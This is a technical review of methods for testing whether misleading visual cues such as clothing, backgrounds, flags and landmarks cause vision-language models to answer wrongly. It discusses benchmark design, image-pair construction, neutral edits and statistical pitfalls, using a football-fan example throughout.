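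Hosseini and colleagues checked for this by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, that gap averaged 10.6 points, compared with 20.4 for the real cues. If about 16 cues per object survived the filters, the true average gap for the selected cues is probably between 10 and 20 points. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong misleading cues, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points with real cues and 5.3 with random rankings, so there is little evidence of an effect.

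A tester can avoid the problem by first splitting the images into two halves, then choosing the cue on one and measuring its gap on the other. Chance differences in the first half will not carry over to the second.

A second problem, which fresh photographs would not remove, is that images with and without a cue usually differ in other ways. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap on COCO was 67.2 points, for keyboards with and without a wrist rest. A photograph in which a detector can find a wrist rest is probably a close view of a desk, where the keyboard is large and easy to see, so the keyboard's size may be a confounder. Similarly, a dog's collar, with a gap of 28.1 points, is easiest to detect when the dog is near the camera. The ranking identifies good candidates, but showing that a cue caused the gap requires images that differ only in that cue.

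SpurLens has been of limited use for clothing so far. Its strongest cues include uniforms for baseball bats, and jerseys and referees for sports balls, but these concern whether an object is present, not who someone is. Hosseini and colleagues left out COCO's "person" class as too broad and too expensive. The closest class to the fan is "baseball player" in HardImageNet, where the strongest cue for both Qwen2-VL and Qwen3.5-9B was a spectator, with a gap of only 6.7 points.

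The filters are also an obstacle, because one of them discards a feature if almost all examples of the target have it. GPT-4 could well answer yes when asked whether almost all footballers have a football shirt, and the procedure would then discard the cue that matters most for the fan. The filter is there because ranking needs enough images without the cue, but the strongest associations are the most likely to fail it. Someone testing the fan example would need to add the shirt by hand and collect photographs of the player in other clothes.

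The procedure is easy to adapt. For player A, the tester would rank photographs of him by how clearly they show the club shirt, ask the model who he is in each one, and compare its answers at the top and bottom of the ranking. The tester would then do the same with photographs of other men and count how often the model names A.

### Starting from errors

The methods above begin with a cue and look for its effect. Yang and colleagues began with wrong answers and looked for the cue, which can uncover cues that nobody would have thought to list. They gave GPT-4o (2024) multiple-choice questions from four existing test sets and narrowed down its errors in stages:

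| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| Questions in the four test sets | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o blamed a misleading cue | 1,717 |
| People agreed | 194 |
| The cue lowered accuracy in generated images | 124 |

At the third stage, GPT-4o received the image, the question, its wrong answer and the right one, and proposed features that might have misled it. The prompt was leading because it stated that the error was most likely due to a spurious correlation. Two members of the research team then reviewed the proposals and accepted only 11% of them.

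A model's own explanation of what misled it may be unreliable. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) gave models a question about a picture with a misleading text hint and misleading marks on the image. In 49 cases involving coloured polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) chose the wrong answer that the cues pointed to. Its explanation mentioned only the text hint in 35 of these cases and acknowledged the marks in only eight.

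In the last stage, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions for each question. Both had the same correct answer, but only one included the suspected cue. For the umbrella on a sunny day, for example, both scenes would be sunny and only one would include an umbrella. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched the description. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max, was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the ten pictures with the cue than on the ten without it.

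The finished test set contains the 124 original questions and 1,240 generated images with the cue. GPT-4.5 sorted the cues into six categories, and the researchers checked the labels:

- *Visual predominance* (37.1%): the model answers about the most eye-catching thing in the picture. For instance, it misdescribes a person sitting in a corner because somebody else is jumping in the centre.
- *Object co-occurrence* (33.1%): the model relies on an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking.
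- *Contextual cues*: the background misleads the model, which may say that a person is wet because there is a lake nearby.
- *Physical properties*: a texture or material causes the mistake, as when the model takes a scarf for a stuffed toy.
- *Visual resemblance*: two things look alike, such as a mannequin and a person.
- *Spatial relationships*: positions suggest an action that isn't happening, such as a kick when two people's legs are close together. Only two of the 124 cues are of this kind.

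The shirt and the stadium fall under object co-occurrence and contextual cues. SpuriVerse also covers different problems, such as a mannequin that looks like a person, so an overall score on it is weak evidence about the effect of clothing or setting.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, seven of which are in the table. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four test sets.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images with cue | Ordinary questions |
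|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o3 (2025) | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions. They evidently tended to give the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, which suggests that the cues affect more than one model. The right comparison for measuring the cue's effect is with the generated images that lack the cue, which Yang and colleagues used to select the questions but left out of their main results. The difference between the last two columns of scores does not measure that effect, because the ordinary questions use different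 photographs and ask about different things.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that option B was the correct answer to more than 60% of the questions in SpuriVerse, so a program that always answered B would beat all 15 models. The imbalance could be a by-product of building the set from model errors, because a model that favours A makes more of its mistakes where B is right. Ye and colleagues shuffled the options before their own tests, and anyone who uses the set should do the same.

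### What a collection of errors can't show

The share of questions selected, 124 of 55,911 or about 0.2%, mostly reflects how strict the selection was, so it doesn't measure how often misleading cues affect answers. The selection left out errors whose cause was unclear, questions that only other models get wrong, and every case in which a cue led GPT-4o to the right answer, as a national team's uniform can when the question is about a player's language. To estimate how common the problem is, a tester would have to draw a random sample of questions, including those the model answered correctly, and measure the cue's effect on each.

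Choosing questions that GPT-4o got wrong also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Its 15.3% score on the original questions comes entirely from those it answered differently the second time. It tied for last among the 15 models on these questions, but came third on the generated images, where its earlier mistakes didn't directly determine the score. The original questions therefore can't be used to rank GPT-4o against the other models.

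The final stage of selection has a different weakness, because ten images per group are too few for a reliable comparison. Suppose that a cue has no effect and that a model's true accuracy is 50% in both groups. Let $X$ be its number of correct answers without the cue and $Y$ the number with it. The question passes if $X - Y \geq 3$, which is the same as $X + (10 - Y) \geq 13$. At 50% accuracy, $X + (10 - Y)$ has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, so

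$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=13}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.13$$

Yang and colleagues needed only one of three models to show the difference. If the models' results are independent, the probability that at least one does so by chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^3 \approx 0.35$$

The models saw the same images, so their results are probably not fully independent, which would put the real figure between 13% and 35%. The figure also depends on accuracy. If true accuracy were 80% in both groups, one model would pass about 8% of the time, and at least one of three would pass about 22% of the time.

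Chance can't explain the whole dataset. If none of the 194 cues had any effect, we would expect about 67 to pass at the 35% rate, but 124 did. Some of the 124 may well have passed by luck. Under the same assumptions, about 37 of them would be false if every real cue passed, and fewer if some real cues failed.

Cues that pass by chance also distort the scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with or without a cue. If the cue passes anyway, the model will appear, on average, to get 32% right with it and 68% without it, a difference of about 37 points before rounding. SpuriVerse scores models on the same generated images that it used to select the questions, so its scores for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on those images are probably too low.

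To correct this, a tester can generate new pictures from the same pairs of descriptions after choosing the questions, preferably more than ten of each, and use only the new ones for scoring. A difference due to luck should disappear on average, while a real effect should remain. The set would still be unfair to GPT-4o, because the cues came from its mistakes. For a fair comparison, the tester should collect errors from every model in the test, or choose the cues without using any model's errors.

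### A shortlist for the fan

The methods in these studies suggest where to start, though none of the studies lists cues for images of football supporters. The cues below are plausible candidates, and each has a rival answer that the tester can write down in advance. In every case the man is a supporter, not a player.

| Cue | Question | Rival answer | Why it is worth testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club shirt with a player's name | Who is this? | The named player | It points to one person, but anyone can buy it |
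| Club shirt without a name | What does he do for a living? | Footballer | Players and supporters both wear it often |
| Full kit, including boots | What does he do for a living? | Footballer | Supporters rarely wear all of it |
| Pitch behind him instead of seats | What does he do for a living? | Footballer | Players are on the pitch far more often |
| Trophy in his hands | What does he do for a living? | Footballer | Like the ski poles, it suggests an activity |
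| National team shirt | What is his native language? | The language of that country | It can supply an answer without recognition |

The two club shirts should be tested first, because they are common in the photographs that supporters take of each other and a tester can change a shirt without touching the face. For the named shirt, the man needs to be looking over his shoulder so that both the name and his face are visible. A scarf is less useful as a misleading cue because it suggests a supporter, which is the right answer. It could also hide the effect of the shirt, so it should appear in both images of a pair or in neither.

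Before building the test, it helps to count how often each cue appears in, say, 200 photographs of the club's players and 200 of its supporters, drawn from the kind of source the model will be used on. The tester can then run a small trial on the model and drop cues that seem to have no effect. The final test should use different photographs, because the tester will have chosen the cues partly for their effect on the ones in the trial.

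## Building image pairs that differ only in the cue

To find out whether a cue causes a wrong answer, a tester needs an *image pair*, two images of the same target that are meant to differ only in the cue. Every way of making such a pair risks changing something else too. Researchers mostly use four methods, and the table applies each to the football fan.

| Method | Applied to the fan | What else may change |
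|---|---|---|
| Remove the surroundings | Cut him out of the stadium and put him on plain grey | Useful context disappears and the image looks unnatural |
| Change the question | Keep the photograph and ask about something less expected in a stadium | The new target may be smaller or harder to make out |
| Paste in a cue | Put a club badge in one corner | The badge may cover something or look like a label |
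| Generate the cue into the scene | Have an image generator move him onto the pitch | His face, his size in the picture and the lighting |

### Removing the surroundings

If the background misleads a model, accuracy should rise when it is removed. The tester outlines the target with a segmentation program, replaces everything outside the outline with a plain colour, and repeats the question.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, did this with pictures that contradict familiar facts, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The pictures covered seven subjects, including animals, logos, flags and game boards, and most of the questions asked the model to count something. Five models from 2025 made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. They gave the answer that would be right for the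 familiar version, such as four legs for the puma, 75.70% of the time.

Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%.

| Model (all 2025) | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without | Familiar answer with background | Familiar answer without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 40.7% | 76.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.6% | 42.5% | 76.6% | 39.7% |
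| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 39.7% | 76.6% | 32.7% |
| o3 | 18.5% | 35.3% | 74.8% | 34.6% |
| o4-mini | 20.3% | 32.5% | 73.7% | 28.5% |

The familiar answer fell by 40.58 points on average, which supports the view of Vo and colleagues that the background encourages it. Accuracy rose by only slightly more than half as much, so other wrong answers must have replaced many of the familiar ones. These other wrong answers grew from about 7% of the total to about 27%. Without the background, the models relied less on what they knew about pumas, but they still often miscounted.

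Part of the change may also come from the editing. For photographs, Vo and colleagues cut out the object with a segmentation program. For flags, boards and other drawn images, they used code to remove the background or make it substantially different, which sometimes changed the design. The elements of a simpler design may be easier to count even if the original wasn't misleading.

Removing the surroundings can also make recognition worse. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) took 2,392 objects from 1,004 photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms and coasts. They showed two models each object, once in its full scene and once alone on grey, and asked them to pick its name from eight options. Without the scene, the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5-13B (2023) rose from 62% to 71%, while that of InternVL3.5-14B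 (2025) fell from 91% to 76%.

The answer options complicate Vilas and colleagues' suggestion that context distracts LLaVA and helps InternVL. Each wrong option was an object typical of one of the other seven kinds of scene, so a model that recognised a kitchen could choose the only kitchen object on the list without looking at the object itself. Both models recognised the full scenes at least 96% of the time, so both could have used this hint, and InternVL's 15-point loss may partly come from losing it. LLaVA's gain may instead come from isolating the object, which makes it obvious which of the many objects in the scene the question is about.

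A tester could remove the hint by drawing the wrong options from the same kind of scene as the target. For the fan, the options would be "footballer", "steward" and "supporter" instead of "footballer", "chef" and "sailor".

A grey background doesn't remove every trace of the setting either. Given only the isolated object, LLaVA chose the correct scene from eight options 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% by chance. A man cut out of a stadium photo still wears a football shirt, which suggests the stadium. If the model still calls him a footballer, the test shows only that it can make the mistake without seeing the stadium.

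The grey background may itself affect the results. The image classifiers that Bersch and colleagues tested did worse on neutral backgrounds, perhaps because a cut-out looks unlike ordinary photographs. This drop in performance could hide the benefit of removing a misleading background.

### Changing the question instead of the image

A tester can avoid editing the photograph by asking about a different object instead. Li and colleagues did this in a small paired study for *ORIC*. They took 50 questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no", from POPE, an older test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. They kept each image and correct answer but changed the object. For a picture of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat. Both were present, but the vehicle was less expected. For a rural scene with a cow, they asked about a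 sheep instead of a truck, where both were absent but the sheep was more plausible.

They scored the models by macro F1. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", and random guessing scores about 50. GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B, all from 2025, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. With a sample of 50 questions, each of the lower scores has a standard error of around 7 points, so chance can't explain a fall of about 40 points.

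Visual difficulty could still explain it. Li and colleagues rule this out too, because the images are identical, but the models had to look for different things in them. A vehicle behind a baseball field may be small or partly hidden, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck. Changing the question changes the target but not the image, so strictly speaking it doesn't produce an image pair.

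The same problem affects their larger benchmark, ORIC-Bench, which has 2,000 questions on 1,000 photographs from COCO. For the "yes" questions, the procedure took objects from the smaller half of those in each photograph, gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects, and kept only the small ones that GPT-5 judged absent. For the "no" questions, it used CLIP to find absent objects that would suit a similar photograph. The best of the 18 vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a macro F1 of 79.6, compared with 88.0 on POPE. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on ORIC-Bench and 88.6 on POPE.

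The objects in the "yes" questions are much smaller than POPE's. In ORIC-Bench, 44.8% are small and 14.0% large, while in POPE 27.6% are small and 37.4% large. Li and colleagues also report recall separately for small, medium and large objects, which makes it possible to estimate how much the difference in size matters. If $w_s$ is the share of objects in size band $s$ and $r_s$ the model's recall in that band, overall recall is

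$$R = \sum_s w_s r_s$$

Combining POPE's recall rates with ORIC-Bench's shares gives the recall to expect if only the sizes had changed.

| Recall on "yes" questions | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 87.7% | 89.4% |
| POPE's rates with ORIC-Bench's sizes | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| ORIC-Bench | 71.7% | 75.3% |

The change in object sizes accounts for about 3 of the 16 points lost by GPT-5 and about 3 of the 14 lost by Qwen3-VL-8B. The remaining 11 to 13 points are the loss within size bands. They are probably an upper estimate of the effect of an unexpected scene, because the bands are broad and don't account for whether an object is blurred, half hidden or hard to name.

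The "no" questions are better evidence in this respect, because an absent object has no size. GPT-5 correctly rejected 96.1% of absent objects when Li and colleagues chose them at random, and 84.5% when they chose plausible ones. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 97.2% to 83.9%. The main alternative explanation here is that something in the picture may look like the absent object, as the cow looks like a sheep.

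The researchers also checked 300 of the questions by hand and found only six errors. They judged the mismatch between object and scene to be strong in 169 of the remaining questions and borderline in 125. A tester who wants a clear contrast could keep only the strong cases.

This method takes little work but is of limited use in the fan example. Asking about a steward in the same photograph would show whether the model overlooks people who are unusual in that part of the ground, but not whether the fan's shirt makes the model call him a player, because the shirt is in the photograph for both questions.

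### Adding flags and landmarks

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) is the largest of these studies that add cues to images. For its test set, ConfusedTourist, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues collected pictures of 243 cultural items from 57 countries: 181 dishes, 38 pieces of traditional clothing and 24 musical instruments. They then added a flag, a landmark or both from another country and asked each model for the item's name and country of origin. The rival answer is known in advance because it is the country whose flag or landmark they added.

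They chose the rival country in two ways. The first used distance, taking the nearest and the farthest country that had an item of the same type. The second compared written descriptions of the items, taking the countries with the most and the least similar ones. Japan, for example, is a similar rival for *lemper*, an Indonesian rice dish wrapped in leaves, because sushi is also wrapped rice.

They then made the images by two methods:

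- *Pasting*: a program shrinks the flag or landmark so that neither side exceeds 20% of the picture's dimensions. It puts flags in the top right corner and landmarks in the bottom left. Each insert covers at most 4% of the picture, and the rest stays as it was.
- *Generation*: Gemini 2.5 Flash Image receives the picture and the cue, with an instruction to show the item as if it were in the rival country. The item has to be in the centre and fill at least a third of the image. The generator adds a suitable supporting object, such as a table for a dish, and leaves out all people.

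The finished set has 5,451 images: 243 originals and 5,208 edited versions. Irawan and colleagues tested 11 models in 14 configurations, because they ran GPT-5 at four settings for the length of its thinking and answers.

Pasted flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 points and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9. Adding both lowered it by no more than the sum of the two separate effects. Across all cues, pasting lowered accuracy by 8.43 points on average, and generation lowered it by 17.34. The maximum figures must be averages over models, because some individual models lost far more. The table shows how often selected models named the right country when the rival was the nearest one.

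| Model (all 2025) | Unedited | Pasted landmark | Pasted flag | Generated landmark | Generated flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high thinking | 66.7% | 63.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 63.4% | 57.8% | 35.1% | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 55.0% | 34.1% | 46.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 47.4% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 14.7% |
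| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 38.4% | 8.1% | 26.1% | 5.7% |

Adding a flag to the corner of the picture lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by almost 37 points. The distance of the flag's country also made a large difference. When the pasted flag came from the farthest country instead of the nearest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 63.5% of the time, close to its score on the unedited pictures. The odds calculation for the fan predicts this pattern. A dish looks much more like a neighbouring country's food than a distant country's, so it provides less evidence against a neighbour's flag.

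Irawan and colleagues report no significant benefit from reasoning, but their figures for GPT-5 suggest that it helped. Pasting in a flag from the nearest country lowered GPT-5's score by 16.9 points with high thinking and 28.3 with minimal thinking, and the drop was also smaller with high thinking for the other choices of rival country.

The edited and unedited scores cover slightly different sets of items. Each geographical group contains 1,266 edited images, or six versions of 211 items, whereas the unedited scores cover all 243. GPT-5's unedited score of 66.7% corresponds to 162 correct answers. Its unedited score on the 211 items could therefore be anywhere from 61.6%, if it answered all 32 missing items correctly, to 76.8%, if it answered them all incorrectly. This mismatch is too small to explain the large effects of flags, but GPT-5's 3.7-point loss from a pasted landmark could disappear.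 Testers should therefore calculate the accuracy drop using the same items for both scores.

### What pasting changes

Pasting leaves almost every pixel of the original unchanged, so it is the easiest edit to check. Its main weakness is that the result looks like a graphic instead of a photograph. Menus and recipe sites often put a small flag beside a dish to show where it comes from, and a model may have learned to treat a flag in the corner as a label. The test would then measure whether the model relies on labels rather than whether a flag on a restaurant wall misleads it.

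It is also hard to interpret why flags have a larger effect than landmarks. A flag is designed to be recognisable from a distance, but a photograph of a palace may be unrecognisable at a fifth of its original width. Pasted landmarks could have a small effect because models discount them or because models can't recognise them. A tester could check by showing the model the shrunken landmark alone and asking which country it is in. Only landmarks that the model recognises at that size are a fair test of whether it follows them.

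An insert can also hide part of the original image. Landmarks always go in one corner and flags in another, so some may cover the edge of a plate or a sleeve. A badge pasted over the fan's surroundings should not cover his face, his clothes or anything that shows he is in the stands.

### Did generation change the items too?

Generation lowered accuracy about twice as much as pasting, which Irawan and colleagues take to mean that a more natural cue is more effective. But the two methods also differ in other ways. Pasting keeps the original surroundings, including anything that points to the right country, while generation replaces them. Generation also enlarges the cue, moves and resizes the item, adds other objects and redraws the whole picture.

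Clothing goes through even more changes. Many of the original pictures showed parts of the wearer's body, so to protect people's privacy, the researchers had an image generator isolate the garment before redrawing it in its new setting. Embroidery that identifies a region could easily change in the process, and the generated images of clothing looked less realistic than those of any other category.

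The prompt told the generator to preserve the item's detail, and Irawan and colleagues present examples in which it seems to have done so. They also scored 130 generated images from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.49. But their scoring guide covers how well the added flag or landmark blends in, including lighting, perspective and visible edges, so an image could score 5 even if the generator had turned one kind of dumpling into another.

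The models' wrong answers provide some indirect evidence. In one set of generated landmark images, where the researchers had chosen the rival by comparing descriptions, GPT-5 with high thinking named the right country 48.1% of the time, compared with 66.7% on the unedited images. It named the rival in 21.3% of its errors, or about 11% of the images, which is too few to explain the whole drop of more than 18 points. Even allowing for the few items missing from this set, GPT-5 must have switched from the right country to a third one in at least 6% of the images.

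When GPT-5 was wrong without naming the rival country, it tended to answer India or China, and Irawan and colleagues suggest that such countries are common in its training data. We would expect this pattern if some items had become harder to recognise and the model guessed. The pattern doesn't prove that, because GPT-5 may also have mistaken some landmarks for those of a third country. Distinguishing these explanations would require generated images without a misleading cue, and neither the paper nor its appendix includes any.

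### A neutral edit of the same size

A *neutral edit* changes the image as much as the cue does but points to no rival. If $A$ is accuracy on the same targets, the neutral version splits the total loss into two parts:

$$A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{cue}} = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{neutral}}) + (A_{\text{neutral}} - A_{\text{cue}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of editing, and the second is the effect of the cue. In an invented example, a model names the right country for 80% of the original images, 70% of the neutral ones and 62% of those with a flag. Accuracy falls by 18 points in total, 10 from editing and 8 from the flag.

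The choice of neutral edit determines what the second bracket measures. A grey rectangle of the same size and in the same corner as a pasted flag controls for the effect of hiding that part of the image. An invented flag also controls for the presence of a flag-like object, so it isolates the effect of the pasted flag's link to the rival country. A real third country's flag is unsuitable because it is itself a misleading cue.

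For generated images, the neutral version should come from the same generator and the same prompt, with one phrase changed. If one image shows a dish in front of the Eiffel Tower, the neutral version could show the dish on the same kind of table in front of an ordinary office block. The generator replaces the original surroundings in both versions, and each goes through it once, so the difference between them has far fewer possible causes. A single neutral scene may have its own quirks, so averaging over several is safer.

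### Passing both images through the same tool

Generated images tend to have a recognisable look, with smoother textures and tidier lighting than photographs. If only the images with the cue are generated, a model may do worse on them because of that look rather than the cue.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to make both the ordinary and the altered images. Their tasks resemble those of Vo and colleagues, with pictures such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. They had Gemini reproduce ordinary pictures from existing datasets with the same object, background, lighting and camera angle, and generate new ones where needed. They then had Gemini edit pictures of this kind to change only the property that the question was about, and reduced all the images to 512 × 512 pixels.

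This control removes the difference between photographs and generated images, but the edited image still goes through Gemini one more time than the original. Gemini generates a stop sign with its usual shape in one pass, then edits it in a second pass to make the diamond-shaped version. Each pass may blur lettering or alter small details. A stricter design would also give the ordinary picture a second pass, with an edit that doesn't affect the answer, such as changing the shape of a cloud.

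Even with good images, a tester should check that two sets have the same correct answers before comparing scores on them. In one task from Wang and colleagues, the model had to say which way an object was facing. The objects faced forwards, backwards, left or right in all the ordinary pictures, and up or down in all the edited ones. Qwen3-VL 32B (2025) scored 93.3% on the ordinary pictures and 45.9% on the edited ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the two sets have no correct answers in common, so the gap may reflect a general difficulty with "up" and "down" instead of expectations about particular objects. The two images in a pair normally have the same correct answer, because the target is the same.

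### Keeping the target unchanged

A mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the target, lets a tester check this directly. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used masks to build a test for segmentation models, which outline whatever a written prompt names. In 593 of the 2,146 cases, they changed the surroundings to suggest something else. For example, they put a skateboarder in the snow and checked whether the model would outline him when asked for a "snowboarder". In every case, the target had to stay within its original mask, and three people checked the results.

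These models don't answer questions, so their scores say little about vision-language models, but the construction carries over. A mask that still fits confirms that the target has the same position and outline. It doesn't confirm that the pixels inside are the same, and a generator could change the skateboarder's face without moving his outline. A simple measure for this is the average difference inside the mask $M$ between the original image $I$ and the edited image $I'$:

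$$d_M = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \left| I'(p) - I(p) \right|$$

Here $p$ is a pixel and $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the mask. If a program pastes a flag outside the mask, $d_M$ is exactly zero, but it is almost never zero when a generator redraws the scene. Because $d_M$ is an average, it can be small even when a small feature, such as an eye, has changed a lot.

The safest solution is to guarantee that the pixels outside the cue are identical in both images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this for brain scans in PriVE-Bench, a benchmark of original and altered images. Each patient had several types of MRI scan that lined up exactly, so the researchers could copy the tumour region from one type into another without changing anything outside the tumour's mask. To change a background instead, a tester can copy the original target back over the generated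 scene. The target is then identical in both images, though its edges and lighting may no longer match the surroundings. Pasting the target into the neutral version in the same way gives both images similar seams.

The target must also stay at the same coordinates in both versions, because moving a face by even a few pixels changes which parts of it share a patch. Both versions should have the same dimensions, because the model may divide a larger or differently shaped image into a different number of image tokens. They should also have the same file format.

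The encoder may represent the target differently in the two images even when the target's pixels are identical, because it mixes information between patches. The pair is still valid, since this is one way a cue could affect the answer, and the test should be able to detect it.

### Checks by people

Automatic measures can't show whether a changed picture still has one clear answer. Wang and colleagues showed two people each image with its question and answer options, but not the intended answer. They kept the image only if both people chose the intended answer and found the image clear and realistic. With six options, two people guessing at random would both choose the intended answer only one time in 36.

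The check removed almost half of the edited images. Of 936 candidates, 510 survived:

| Task | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of legs on an animal | 302 | 36.4% |

Without this check, a model that correctly counted four legs on a failed edit would have been marked wrong. Failed edits may well tend to show the familiar version, because image generators are also biased towards it. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four.

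Rejecting failed edits can also bias the comparison. The edited images that pass are likely to be clear, simple views, since those are easier to edit. If the tester keeps every original but only the edits that pass, the edited set becomes easier for reasons unrelated to the cue. It is better to drop the whole pair whenever either image fails.

Two groups of people should check image pairs with misleading cues. One group should see only the target, cut out from both versions, and say whether it is the same person or object. The other group should see a complete image and answer the same question as the model. If people also mistake the fan for a player once he is on the pitch, the picture may no longer contain enough evidence for the right answer, and the model's error is much weaker evidence that the cue misled it.

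The tester also needs to know the model's accuracy on the unedited images. Sun and colleagues tested each model on these originals first, and GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on them and 46.7% on the altered images, while Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Without the score on the originals, a reader might attribute all of GPT-5's errors on the altered images to the alterations, even though it also missed more than a fifth of the questions on the originals. The wording may also have contributed to the errors, because the main prompts reminded the model of the usual expectation before asking about the image. A test of a visual cue should leave such reminders out of the prompt.

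### A set of images for the fan

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a pitch behind the fan makes a model call him a footballer. The starting point is a photograph of him in the stands, with the question "What does this man do for a living?" and a known correct answer, such as "teacher". Nothing in the photograph may reveal that answer, though, so a question with a visible answer is better: "Is this man a player or a spectator?" The tester then makes four versions:

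| Version | Background | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The seats in the photograph | Shows whether the model can answer at all |
| Regenerated | The same seats, reproduced by the generator | Measures the effect of the generator |
| Neutral edit | A different block of seats | Measures the effect of replacing the background |
| Cue edit | The pitch | Adds the misleading cue |

In the last three versions, the tester copies the man's original pixels back into place. The main comparison is between the neutral edit and the cue edit, because both show the same man in front of a new background from the same generator.

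Even with careful editing, moving him from the seats to the pitch removes evidence that he is a spectator as well as adding a misleading cue. A fifth version, with a plain wall behind him, separates the two effects. If the model calls him a player as often in front of the wall as on the pitch, the errors probably come from removing the seats, and the pitch itself adds little.

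## Testing clothing as a cue to who someone is

The most direct way to test whether the fan's shirt misleads a model would be to start with a photograph of someone the model can name, change only the shirt, and ask for the name again. Searches of a preprint archive in December 2026 found no study that did this with a vision-language model. The available evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from systems that match photographs of people without naming them, and the rest comes from cases where a model gave the wrong name but nobody has isolated the cause.

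### Matching people after a change of clothes

*Person re-identification* means matching images of the same person across different cameras, without necessarily identifying the person by name. A system receives one image, the *query*, and ranks a collection of other images, the *gallery*, by how likely each is to show the same person. *Rank-1 accuracy* is the share of queries for which the top-ranked image does show the same person.

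In some tests, people wear the same clothes in the query and gallery images, while in others they have changed. Comparing a method's scores on the two gives a rough idea of how much it relies on clothing. The PRCC dataset allows both tests. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) lists same-clothes scores for eight methods, and seven of them, including the paper's own, reach 100% rank-1 accuracy. The table compares these seven methods' scores with the ones the paper lists for them when people change clothes.

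| Method | Same clothes | Changed clothes | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL (2022) | 100.0% | 55.2% | 44.8 |
| RFLNet (2025) | 100.0% | 58.1% | 41.9 |
| FA-ReID (2025) | 100.0% | 63.7% | 36.3 |
| MADE (2024) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 35.7 |
| CSCI (2025) | 100.0% | 66.2% | 33.8 |
| DIFFER (2025) | 100.0% | 68.5% | 31.5 |
| MINER (2026) | 100.0% | 74.5% | 25.5 |

MINER's lead is smaller than it looks in the table. *DIFFER* (2025) scores much lower, but *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification* (2026) reports 74.1% to 74.6%, depending on which vision-language model writes its clothing descriptions. The best methods of 2026 perform almost equally well, and they still match the wrong person in about a quarter of searches.

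These systems are specialised, and several learn to ignore clothing. Nir and colleagues also list a score for EVA-CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder similar to those in many vision-language models. Without any training on re-identification, it found the right person in 39.3% of the changed-clothes searches. They give no same-clothes score for it, so the effect of changing clothes on its accuracy is unknown.

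Clothing may not account for all the losses in the table. The changed-clothes test matches pictures from camera A with pictures from camera C, and the view or lighting of those two cameras may also make matching harder.

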